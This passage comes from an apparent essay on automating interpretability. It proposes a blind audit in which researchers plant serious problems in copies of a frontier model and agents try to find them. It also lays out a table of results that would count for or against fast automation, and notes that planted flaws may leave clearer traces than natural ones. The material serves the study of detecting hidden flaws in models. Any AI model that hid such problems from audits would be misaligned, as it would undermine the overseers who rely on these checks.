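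Researchers can reuse software, test questions and general methods on each new model, but they mostly have to rebuild dictionaries and labels. Tools that they can refit in days, such as the Jacobian lens, therefore have a better chance of keeping up with new models than a complete inventory that takes a year to build.

### Results that would change the forecast

A blind audit would be the best test of Amodei's aim. One team would plant serious problems in some copies of a frontier model, leave other copies unchanged, and give all the copies to agents that don't know which are which. Some agents would have access to activations and others only to prompts and answers. The problems should differ from those the tools' designers used during development.

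Even if the agents found all 20 planted problems in a small audit, their true detection rate for similar problems could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. They would also have to clear nearly all the unchanged copies, since an agent that reported a problem in every model would find all 20 too.

| Test | Result in favour of fast automation | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audit of a frontier model | Agents with activations find over 90% of planted problems, raise few false alarms and clearly beat agents without them | Access to activations makes little difference |
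| Explanations of 100 randomly chosen decisions | Most correctly predict the effects of new interventions | The success rate stays near a quarter |
| Replacing thousands of neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions | The model loses little performance | Errors accumulate even as individual descriptions improve |
| Moving the tools to a new frontier model | Agents refit and recheck them within weeks | People need months to rebuild them |
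| Investigating a real incident | Activations reveal a cause missing from the transcripts, and fixing it stops the behaviour | Investigators still learn almost everything from transcripts |

The audit and the incident investigation test detection and diagnosis, while the neuron replacement measures how close researchers are to a complete account. A good result on one wouldn't guarantee good results on the others. Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the extra training that creates them can leave unusually clear traces. Developers could check this by keeping older versions of their models and testing whether new tools find serious problems that people discovered only after release.
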